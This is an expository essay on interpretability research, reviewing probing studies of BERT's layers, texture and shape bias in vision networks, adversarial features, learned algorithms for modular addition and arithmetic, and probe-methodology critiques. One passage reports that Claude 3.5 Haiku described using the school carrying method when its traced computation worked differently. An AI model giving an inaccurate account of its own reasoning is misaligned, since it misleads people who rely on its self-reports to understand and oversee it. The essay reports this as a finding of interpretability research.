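The word weights were much steadier. In nearly every sentence, the probe relied on the same word at every layer, usually one that made linguistic sense. For tense it relied on the verb or its ending, for the number of the subject on the subject noun, and for swapped clauses on the conjunction between them. We would expect this if the verb's vector carries tense through the whole network, but it is only modest evidence against a pipeline, because a pipeline's tagger would also attach tense to the verb and pass it on.

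The exception was tree depth, where the probe relied on prepositions mainly in early layers (average layer 3.19), on verbs later (5.03), and on nouns later still (7.33). A classical pipeline would make all these distinctions in one tagging stage. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that information from a single stage can occupy different layers, but they don't know how it relates to tree depth. The evidence also depends on treating a probe's weights as a measure of importance, which they acknowledge is controversial.

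### Where information first appears

A pipeline's designers put the tagger at the point where the system adds tags, regardless of how long later stages keep using them. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, argue that researchers should apply the same standard to networks. The layer with the highest probe accuracy may only be the one where information has finished accumulating, so they measured what each layer adds to the one before:

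gain at layer ℓ = accuracy with layers ℓ and ℓ − 1 together − accuracy with layer ℓ − 1 alone

They compared two pairs of tasks with an expected order. A network should find a word's usual part of speech before an unusual one, such as "will" as a noun, and a word's parent in the dependency tree (the word it attaches to) before its grandparent. They tested seven BERT models, each trained on one language, and the table gives averages across them.

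| What the probe predicts | Layer of highest accuracy | Layer of largest gain | Share of all gains in layers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual part of speech | 3.6 | 2.1 | 76% |
| Unusual part of speech | 6.1 | 1.3 | 77% |
| Parent | 6.1 | 2.1 | 67% |
| Grandparent | 6.7 | 2.0 | 61% |

Accuracy peaks in the expected order, but most of the information for every task appears in the first three layers. Parents come slightly before grandparents by the last measure, while unusual tags appear no later than usual ones, and perhaps earlier.

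The first layer with access to context helped the most with unusual tags. These are hard examples by design, since a probe that always guesses a word's usual tag gets them all wrong. This complicates Tenney and colleagues' explanation that their own early gains came from easy examples, though Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest that even these cases may depend on surprisingly shallow clues.

The results varied between models, however. The first layer supplied about half of the gains for part-of-speech tags in Finnish BERT and almost none in Turkish BERT. The models differed in training data and other details as well as language, so the study can't show what caused the variation. The measure also assumes that information builds up one layer at a time, although these networks can carry it past a layer unchanged.

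### Parts of speech in Dutch

De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, repeated the layer-by-layer approach on BERTje, a Dutch model, and on a multilingual BERT. Tagging, parsing, named entities and coreference appeared across the layers in roughly the order reported for English. This makes it less likely that the original result was specific to one network or language, although the method had the same weaknesses.

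They then looked at tagging mistakes word by word. For 85% of the test words, all 26 probes (13 per model, one for each layer including layer 0) got the tag right. Among the remaining 1,720 words, nouns and names became recognisable early, while recognition of verbs kept improving for several more layers. Recognition of pronouns, determiners and similar grammatical words improved over about six layers and then levelled off. Adjectives and adverbs became harder to recognise again in the later layers.

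For some words, the probes' predictions went from right to wrong and back to right across the layers. Probes on BERTje correctly tagged "Duitstalig" ("German-language") as an adjective in the first layers, mislabeled it as a name in layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and tagged it correctly again in higher layers. De Vries and colleagues consider the mistake reasonable because the word's meaning is somewhat name-like.

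A tagging stage that assigned each word a label and passed it on would not produce this pattern. The researchers conclude that both models behave somewhat like a pipeline across tasks, but that the information for a single task is spread over many layers. They advise combining activations from several layers instead of picking the best one.

### Word identity and inflection in 25 models

Most of this research concerns BERT and other small models from around 2019. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) covers six languages and 25 models, from BERT to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Li and Subramani trained probes to predict each word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", and its inflection, such as past tense or plural.

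Linear probes identified inflection almost equally well at every layer, generally scoring between 90% and 100%, with somewhat lower scores for Turkish. For base forms, they usually scored 80% to 100% in the first layers, and then their scores declined. The scores fell from about 90% to 30% in DeBERTa-v3-Large but much less in Pythia-6.9B. Nonlinear probes' scores declined less, so some of the information remained in a form that a linear probe can't extract.

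This resembles what Niu and colleagues found in BERT, where surface information was strongest early and grammatical information lasted through most of the network. But base form is much harder for a probe to predict than inflection, because there are thousands of base forms and far fewer inflections. The base-form probes also had almost no selectivity, so they may mostly have memorised individual words. Inflection is often visible in a word's spelling, so a network needs little processing to make it readable in the first layer. Probing for these properties doesn't test whether parsing comes before semantic roles or coreference.

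Li and Subramani's paper has changed scope between versions. The title of the August 2025 version named word identity and inflection. An October 2025 abstract, under the title *Echoes of BERT*, reported a hierarchy across eight linguistic tasks. By April 2026 the title again named only the two properties, which are also the subject of the version they published in July 2026. The current version is therefore evidence about those two properties, not the full sequence of stages.

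### How strict the pipeline has to be

Defenders of the pipeline view can reply that they claimed an order only in aggregate. Tenney and colleagues themselves reported that single sentences could depart from the order and that semantic information was spread across the network. The variation between sentences in GridLoc's results is compatible with that claim.

The reply is less effective against the criticism of averages, because the aggregate claim depends on them. Methods that don't use an average layer provide better support. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, for example, also found that meaning becomes prominent later than grammar in DeepSeek-V3. But grammar stayed readable throughout the model, so the result fits overlapping ranges of layers with different starting points at least as well as it fits a chain of stages.

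Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a classical pipeline. Niu and colleagues call it naive to treat the pipeline as the traditional design of language systems. The early machine-translation researchers who carried ambiguities forward already distinguished word-level, syntactic and semantic processing. Niu and colleagues trace the later, stricter version to engineers' heavy reliance on classical logic and psychologists' arguments that people process sentences in separate modules. Researchers began to qualify the stricter version almost immediately, calling it a convenient abstraction and describing language processing as "highly flexible" or "even opportunistic".

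Later software did use chains of stages, so the comparison with BERT has some basis. But a network that mostly resolves grammar early, and revises it when the meaning requires, may be close to what many researchers already believed about language processing. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that BERT's gradual shifts between layers might seem to fit this looser idea, though they consider the published probing results too unclear to confirm it. The looser idea is also much easier to satisfy, since it would cover almost any network in which information about words is strongest in early layers and information about meaning in late ones.

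## The view that networks solve the task in other ways

On the third view, researchers who look for the old stages, as those who hold the first two views do, can miss most of what a network does. Training adjusts the weights only to lower the final loss, so the network may learn any calculation that gives the right answers, including one that no engineer would have designed. A probe for edges or parts of speech can't reveal such a calculation.

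Most of the evidence comes from vision and arithmetic. In vision, researchers can build images in which two clues point to different answers. In arithmetic, they know the textbook method exactly and can compare it with what a network does.

### Texture against shape

Classical vision systems combined edges into shapes and shapes into objects, and many researchers assumed that convolutional networks did the same. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with cue-conflict images. They used a program that repaints one photograph with the texture of another, so that a picture might have the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They showed 1,280 such images, covering 16 categories, to people and to networks trained on ImageNet. The score ignores answers that match neither cue:

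shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50, trained on repainted photographs | 81% |

GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, the architecture in which Olah and colleagues traced the curve and car circuits. A network can evidently have orderly detectors for curves and wheels and still rely on texture in more than two-thirds of these decisions.

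The last row of the table comes from a network trained on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph had the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer predicted the class, and the same architecture learned to rely mostly on shape. So a standard ResNet-50 can use shape, but ordinary ImageNet training does little to make it do so.

These results are evidence against the claim that networks identify objects by their overall shape, at least when shape and texture conflict. Later studies found that shape information could still be decoded from the middle layers of networks whose answers followed texture.

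### Classification from small patches

A network could rely on texture only if small details were enough for the task. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how far small details go. They altered ResNet-50 so that none of its units could take in more than a small square of the image. The resulting network, called a BagNet, works out how strongly each patch suggests each class and then averages over all n patches:

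score(class) = (1/n) × Σ evidence for the class in patch i, over all patches

The positions of the patches do not affect the score. A picture of five loose wheels would get a higher score for "bicycle" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

The correct class was among the network's top five predictions 87.6% of the time with patches of 33 × 33 pixels from 224 × 224 images, and 80.5% of the time with patches of 17 × 17, about the same as AlexNet. Brendel and Bethge could also see which patches mattered. The network often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera.

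A BagNet has to work this way, but some ordinary networks behave similarly. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled images while preserving local texture, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, though people found many of them very hard to recognise. They also masked several parts of an image, first one at a time and then together. In VGG-16, parts more than about 30 pixels apart had nearly independent effects on the answer. The parts interacted more in deeper and more accurate networks, so those networks probably take some account of how parts fit together.

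BagNets show that classifying ImageNet photographs largely doesn't require assembling objects from parts. This weakens one common argument for rediscovery, that a network must have learned to assemble objects because the task requires it. But how well the local method works depends on the kind of images used in training. When Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested a BagNet with 9 × 9 patches on their repainted images, it scored 10.0%, compared with 70.0% on ordinary photographs.

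The BagNet method also resembles an older engineering approach. Before 2012, many successful recognition systems described an image by counting local features from a fixed vocabulary, without recording where in the image they appeared. These systems reached up to 75% on the same measure. Brendel and Bethge suggest that deep networks improved on them mostly through better tuning rather than a different strategy. If so, a network that does not build up from edges to parts to objects may have rediscovered a different classical pipeline.

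### Predictive patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks also rely on patterns that are invisible to people, unlike fur or fingers, which people can recognise once someone points them out. They started from adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for a person to notice that still make a network give the wrong answer.

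They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y × f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero

Here E is the average over all images. The feature is robust if it remains useful after the most damaging small change δ that the rules allow:

E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero

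A useful feature is non-robust if it stops predicting the label when the input is changed slightly to fool the classifier. Ordinary training rewards robust and non-robust features equally. "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" says that a tail or ears are "no more natural" to a classifier than any other feature that predicts equally well.

To show that non-robust features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They took a photograph of, for example, a cat, picked another class at random, such as dog, and made tiny changes to the picture until a trained network classified it as a dog. They then labelled it "dog", although a person would still see a cat. They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

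On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, the new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original images. The altered images may still have contained faint visible traces of the assigned class, so a second version gave every class the label of one fixed other class. Visible features then consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but accuracy was still 43.7%.

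This evidence is compatible with edges or curves being decodable from the network, and even with the network using them. But it shows that a list of familiar stages can be correct and still omit much of what determines the network's answer. A researcher who had found every classical stage in such a network could still be unable to predict its response to a slightly altered photograph.

### How strong is the texture bias?

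Several studies have questioned the cue-conflict test. The repainting program covers the background as well as the object, so texture takes up more of the image than shape does. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing texture from the background raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted images did.

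The score can also be based on a minority of answers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that when ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose from all their labels, they named the shape in only 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. The researchers built a replacement test that shows shapes and textures in separate images and measures how high the network ranks the correct label for each. On this test ResNet-50 had almost no preference, with a texture score of 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.77 on the older images. However, the new test measures how well a network recognises each cue alone, not which cue it follows when the two conflict.

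Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs. When they smoothed away fine texture but kept the main edges, a ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy. When they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall outline, the network kept 83%. With a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up smaller parts, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. They concluded that such networks depend mainly on local shape. A ResNet-50 trained by more modern methods kept 62% on the 6 × 6 shuffle, so the weakness isn't inherent to the architecture.

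Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, objected that shuffling may damage images more than smoothing does. They used hand-designed image features to estimate how much each alteration reduced the differences between categories, and compared alterations that did about equal damage. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring the image than from distorting its shapes, which suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape. But the blur also weakens small contours, so it may hurt networks that rely on local shape too.

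These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. In all of them, standard convolutional networks depend heavily on detail within small regions, and the researchers differ over whether to call that detail texture or local shape. The evidence that networks rediscover the early classical stages is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they rediscover the stage that puts an object's overall form together.

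Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, attributes networks' reliance on texture over shape to convolution itself, because each unit covers a small region and pooling discards exact positions. Kayyam trained networks on tiny images of striped squares and dotted circles, which could be told apart by either shape or texture. When the textures were then swapped, the networks classified the images by texture. But texture alone also worked better than shape alone in the networks without convolution, so convolution can't be the whole cause.

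Training can also greatly change the result. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated infant eyesight by starting with blurred, low-contrast images in weak colours and gradually making them sharper. On 1.5 million images, this raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 0.34 to 0.90 but made it somewhat less accurate. A milder version reached 0.70 and was slightly more accurate than ordinary training. Low contrast contributed much more than blur.

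### Shape and detail in vision-language models

Models that combine vision with language are closer to people but still differ from them. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested vision-language models of the time on the cue-conflict images, and those that could answer in multiple-choice form had shape biases between 52.9% and 73.8%. Kim and colleagues found a significant preference for shape in every version they tested of OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two families of large vision transformers. However, vision-language models still have trouble recognizing overall form. When Lu and colleagues tested models on abstract shapes hidden in the layout of a scene, GPT-4o found the shape in about 15% of images and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21%, although the prompts told them to look for one. The infant-style ResNet-50 found it in 36%.

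Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on newer models in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*. They combined the coarse structure of one photograph with the fine detail of another. People named the object in the coarse image 79.5% of the time, compared with 44.1% for Gemma-4-12B, 55.8% for Qwen3.5-9B and 60.4% for InternVL3.5-8B. Explicitly asking Gemma-4-12B for the object in the coarse image raised its figure only to 56.5%.

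Prompts may have failed to bring out several of the cues because these were only weakly encoded in the visual part of the model, where linear probes had difficulty decoding them. For those cues, the evidence goes against even the weakest claim of rediscovery, that the information can be read from the model, although linear probes might have missed information in another form.

### Adding numbers on a circle

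Modular addition leaves less room for argument than vision, where researchers can dispute what counts as shape. It is addition on a clock face, where 8 + 7 = 3 because the count starts again after 12. An ordinary program does this in two stages, first adding to get 15 and then subtracting 12.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on the same task with a dial of 113 numbers and worked out the method the networks had learned. The networks place each number at an angle on a circle and add by rotating. With 12 numbers, each step is 30°, so 8 sits at 240° and 7 at 210°. The network doesn't add the angles directly. It stores each one as a cosine and a sine, and combines them with the angle-addition formulas from school trigonometry:

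cos(240° + 210°) = cos 240° × cos 210° − sin 240° × sin 210° = 0.433 − 0.433 = 0

sin(240° + 210°) = sin 240° × cos 210° + cos 240° × sin 210° = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1

A cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 mean 90°, the position of 3. To choose its answer, the network gives every candidate c the score cos(30° × (8 + 7 − c)). *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this step to winding the clock back by each candidate in turn. The right answer brings the clock back to zero and scores 1.

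The neighbouring answers 2 and 4 score 0.87, close to the correct answer's 1, and on a dial of 113 numbers the neighbours would score more than 0.99. The network separates the answers more clearly by repeating the calculation on several circles with different step sizes. If a second circle uses steps of 150°, the correct answer again scores 1, for a total of 2, but 2 and 4 score −0.87 and their totals fall to zero. The best wrong answers are then 1 and 5, with a total of 1 each.

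Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the activations that corresponded to particular frequencies. They also found that the networks first memorised the training examples, then gradually built the rotation method, and finally lost the memorised answers.

The rotation method does not need the intermediate result 15, since 450° and 90° are the same point on the circle. No part of the network has to compute the ordinary sum and pass it on, so in this case the network neither uses the classical stage nor has a distinct part for it. A probe might still recover 15, because the activations contain both of the numbers being added.

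On the other hand, this method uses only familiar mathematics, and researchers could understand it once they stopped looking for the textbook procedure. The task also suits circles unusually well, and the networks were trained on nothing else. Still, the method isn't limited to one network design. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

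### The clock and the pizza

Small changes in a network's design may lead it to learn a different method. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) calls the rotation method the "clock" and describes a second method, the "pizza", in closely related networks. The pizza method also puts the numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of multiplying sines and cosines.

For 8 + 7, the points at 240° and 210° have a midpoint at 225°. Doubling that angle gives 450°, which is the same as 90°, again the position of 3. For 1 + 2, the midpoint is on the opposite side of the circle, at 45°, and doubling it also gives 90°. The network's simple nonlinear functions can treat opposite directions alike, which produces the effect of doubling.

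The midpoint lies closer to the centre when the two numbers are further apart, and this weakens the score. If ω is the size of one step, then

clock score = cos(ω(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| × cos(ω(a + b − c))

The correct answer to both 8 + 7 and 9 + 6 is 3, but the pizza method gives it a score of 0.97 for the first sum and 0.71 for the second. The clock method gives it a score of 1 for both, so researchers can tell the methods apart by checking whether the scores depend on the distance between the inputs. For 8 + 2, the two points are exactly opposite, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which gives no direction. On a dial with an odd number of positions, no two points are exactly opposite, and pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

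According to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), the claimed clocks came from networks that could learn their attention weights, and the claimed pizzas came from networks with constant attention. If so, researchers can't assume that two networks that perform the same task with near-perfect accuracy use the same intermediate steps.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two methods are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, by which certain sets of remainders together identify a number. For example, 3 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves remainder 0 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 4. In one of Zhong and colleagues' pizza networks, with 59 numbers, a group of neurons that responded to a given number also responded to numbers about 4 places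 away. In both pizza and clock networks, each group narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates, and several groups together leave only one.

Both accounts can be right, because they describe the network at different levels. The same difficulty arises with claims about language, since two networks could both "parse" in a broad sense but compute the parse in unrelated ways.

### How language models add

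Language models learn arithmetic with everything else in their training text, so they are a better test of what ordinary training produces. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) reports that they do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules that each favour some answers over others. A single neuron may respond when the result should fall in a certain range or contain a certain pattern of digits. For example, one neuron in layer 30 of a model raises the likelihood of answers such as "5", "05" and "005", and the researchers labelled it partly as a rule for results between 4 and 6. Each rule is too weak to determine the answer alone, but many of them together favour the right one.

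Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar division of labour in 2025, when they used sparse features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. People learn at school to add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The model instead used parallel paths. One estimated that the answer was near 92. Another worked out the last digit, using features that respond to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Together, these give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

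When Anthropic's researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, its reply described carrying the 1. The model had presumably learned that explanation from human text, separately from the method it used.

The evidence for rediscovery here is mixed. The last-digit path closely matches one step of the school method, and it is a recognisable part of the network that passes its result to later parts. But the model doesn't follow the school order, and the tracing found no carrying step. Not finding that step is weaker evidence than finding the two paths, because the tracing reconstructs only part of what the model computes. Each heuristic can also be understood separately, so this case, like modular addition, is stronger evidence that the network doesn't use the classical algorithm than that people can't understand the network.

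### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A conventional program for predicting orbits works in stages. It calculates the force on a planet from Newton's law, F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. It then converts the force into an acceleration and updates the planet's velocity and position. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also learns the law.

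Researchers trained a transformer on simulated solar systems until it could predict planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it briefly to predict the force on a planet and examined its predictions in new cases. A network that already represented the force should need only a little of this training to predict it correctly, but the transformer's predictions were poor. When the researchers used a program to find the simplest formula that fitted those predictions, the formula looked nothing like Newton's law and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

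The experiment is a stricter test than an ordinary probe because it measures whether the network can use the information for a new task. Its result is evidence against the claims that the network uses Newton's force or has a distinct part that computes it. It is weaker evidence against the claim that force can be decoded from the network, since force might be present in a form that brief further training doesn't use.

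The failure is also less strange than it first appears, because predicting a planet's next position doesn't require calculating a force. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and continuing an ellipse at the right speed is enough to make the prediction. The training task required only such predictions. Newton's law becomes useful when the same knowledge has to cover new situations, such as a falling object or a spacecraft, and the network's training data included none.

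## Whether the network uses the information that probes can read

Most of the evidence for classical stages comes from probes, which can't show whether the network uses the property they find. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, adds that a probe may have found only something that correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech.

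### The input already contains the information

Anyone who can parse English can work out the parse of a sentence from its words, so it may seem unremarkable that a probe can work it out from BERT's activations. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turned this objection into a mathematical argument. They define the information that a representation R carries about a property T, such as part of speech, as the uncertainty it removes:

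I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag at the outset, and H(T | R) is what remains for someone who knows R. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence S and nothing else. By a basic theorem, the data-processing inequality, such a calculation can lose information about T but never add any:

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S))

Pimentel and colleagues also assume that BERT never produces the same vector for two different words or contexts. Someone with unlimited computing power could then recover the sentence from its vectors, so on this measure BERT's activations must contain exactly as much information about syntax as the plain text does.

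One study tested how much multilingual BERT adds in practice in eleven languages. The baseline was fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In English, the initial uncertainty about a word's part-of-speech tag was 3.61 bits. The fastText probe left 0.39 bits and the BERT probe left 0.23, so context removed only another 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. BERT beat the baseline on tags in five of the eleven languages. It did better in all eleven on dependency labels, such as subject and object, but by at most 12%.

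In Turkish, the BERT probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about tags, compared with 0.23 for the fastText probe. A perfect BERT probe could not leave more uncertainty than a perfect fastText probe, because BERT's vector for a word determines the word, which in turn determines its fastText vector. The BERT probe evidently failed to learn this mapping from about 38,000 training words.

The Turkish result also points to the usual reply, which Pimentel and colleagues largely accept. Information can be present in principle but very hard to extract, and a network's later layers, like probes, can do only limited computation. The pixels of a photograph determine whether it shows a cat, but no weighted sum of pixel values gives the answer. *Before the Choice* (2026) makes the same point about language models, saying that researchers study how a model organises and uses information already in its input.

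### Measuring how easy the information is to extract

If ease of extraction is what matters, researchers need to know how much of the work the probe does itself. Hewitt and Liang compared probes of different sizes on the first layer of ELMo, using both real part-of-speech tags and random ones:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
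| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The bigger probes gained 0.1 points on real tags and more than 20 points on random tags, so their high scores are poor evidence about how ELMo arranges grammatical information.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may score slightly higher on the first layer because individual words are easier to identify there, which helps a probe memorise. Many claims about the order of stages are based on differences between layers that are no larger than this.

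Pimentel and colleagues object that random tags make an unnatural comparison. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best solution is a lookup table. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, since people learn words partly by memory. They argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe available.

The two positions measure different things. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) credits Zhu and Rudzicz with a formula that connects them:

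probe's average loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + the probe's own error

Pimentel and colleagues want the last term to be as small as possible, so that the loss indicates how much information is present. Someone studying how easily the information can be extracted would instead measure the effort needed to make that term small.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure that effort directly. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations x for a set of words, but only Alice has the tags y. She wants to send Bob the tags in as few bits as possible, using a probe's predictions to compress them:

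cost of the tags = −Σ log₂ p(y_i | x_i), over all words i

If the probe gave a tag a probability of 1/2, sending that tag takes 1 bit; if it gave a probability of 1/8, sending the tag takes 3 bits. Bob needs the same probe to decode the message, so the total must also include the bits needed to communicate the probe.

Alice doesn't have to send the probe's weights. She sends the first 0.1% of the tags uncompressed, and she and the receiver train identical probes on them. She uses her probe to compress the next batch, then both retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until all the tags are sent. If the activations arrange tags in a simple way, the probe soon predicts well and the rest of the message is short. Random tags need many bits for longer, because the tags of familiar words don't help the probe predict the tag of a new one.

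| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173,000 bits | 302,000 bits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96,000 bits | 515,000 bits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115,000 bits | 717,000 bits |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took nearly twice as many bits to encode. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs, and the random tags took more bits in all of them, even though accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight.

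A separate experiment replaced ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random ones. Probes on layer 1 scored 95.7% on part-of-speech tags with random weights and 97.8% with trained ones. The code length was 294,000 bits with random weights and 192,000 with trained ones, compared with 462,000 for the word vectors alone. Training made the tags easier to extract, but over half of the reduction in code length came from mixing in neighbouring words, which even random weights do.

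A short code shows that another layer could use the information cheaply. It doesn't show that any layer does.

### Properties that the task does not need

Ravichander and colleagues tested this gap with networks that judged whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on past-tense sentences, where tense could not help with the task, and others on equally large samples of mixed tenses. In the network design where probes did best, they recovered tense 82.79% of the time after past-tense training and 82.93% after mixed training. When the networks started from random word vectors instead of pretrained ones, the figures fell to 63.07% and 63.75%. Probes could therefore read tense about equally well whether or not it could have helped with the task.

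They then built an artificial task in which no information could come from earlier training. The network saw two strings of letters and had to judge whether both began with the same letter, a or b. They inserted the letter c at a random place in half of the strings, which did not affect the answer. Probes could still tell well above chance whether a string contained a c. Networks with fewer units performed the task equally well but kept less information about c, so networks with spare capacity may retain irrelevant details.

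A readable stage could likewise be something that the network carries along from its input. To find out, researchers have to change it.

### Amnesic probing on BERT

Elazar and colleagues change the activation h by projecting out the directions that a linear probe relies on. For a single direction w of length 1, this means replacing h with h − (w·h)w, after which the probe's weights give zero for every word. They repeat this with new probes until none beats guessing the most common label by more than one percentage point. The rest of the network then makes its predictions from what is left. For comparison, they also project out the same number of random directions.

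They applied this to the last layer of the 12-layer BERT, where the activation for each word has 768 dimensions. The network had to predict words that were visible in its input and originally got 94% of them right.

| Deleted property | Probe accuracy before deletion | Guessing the most common label | Directions deleted | Words correct after deletion | Words correct after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
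| Dependency labels | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part-of-speech tags | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part-of-speech tags | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Phrase starts | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Phrase ends | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much deleting a property harmed BERT's predictions, although six properties are too few to say much about the general relationship. The mismatch was clearest for phrase boundaries, which probes found far more often than chance even though deleting them slightly improved BERT's predictions.

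The probe's score doesn't track the damage from deletion here because only the damage depends on what the rest of the network does with the activations. After the last layer, BERT only has to predict a word. Information that the word is a determiner helps with that, but information about where a phrase starts may no longer matter. BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words to be predicted and deleted phrase-start information from individual layers, the damage was greatest at layers 5 and 7, though still small.

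With the target words hidden, deleting information about broad part-of-speech tags cut BERT's accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3% and on determiners from 82.3% to 16.6%, but accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In examples that the researchers inspected, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". One would expect these mistakes from a network that had lost the distinction between grammatical and content words.

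The results by layer don't support inferring the order of processing from probe scores. The pipeline account places part-of-speech tagging in the early layers. With words visible, probes could easily read broad part-of-speech tags at every layer, but deleting the tags reduced accuracy most at layer 11, by 41 points. With words hidden, deletion did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes read the tags accurately only towards the top layers.

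### Deleting more than the property

The largest drop in accuracy in the table, from removing dependency labels, is misleading. Elazar and colleagues deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions to remove them, and deleting 738 random dimensions was nearly as harmful. When the target words were hidden, both deletions left accuracy at 4.67%, so that comparison provides no evidence that BERT uses dependency labels.

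Deletion can also remove something that is only correlated with the property. Take the invented hotel-review network from the first section, which added up only the first number in each activation and ignored the second, a marker for nouns. Suppose that in the probe's training data most nouns happened to be favourable, so that the probe settled on the slanted direction w = (0.6, 0.8). Projecting out w changes the activations as follows:

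| Word | Before | w·h | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| spotless | (+2, −1) | 0.4 | (1.76, −1.32) |
| filthy | (−2, −1) | −2.0 | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| room | (0, +1) | 0.8 | (−0.48, 0.36) |

The total for a review with one "spotless" and four nouns like "room" falls from +2 to −0.16, so its label changes from favourable to unfavourable. The experimenter might wrongly conclude that the network relied on nouns.

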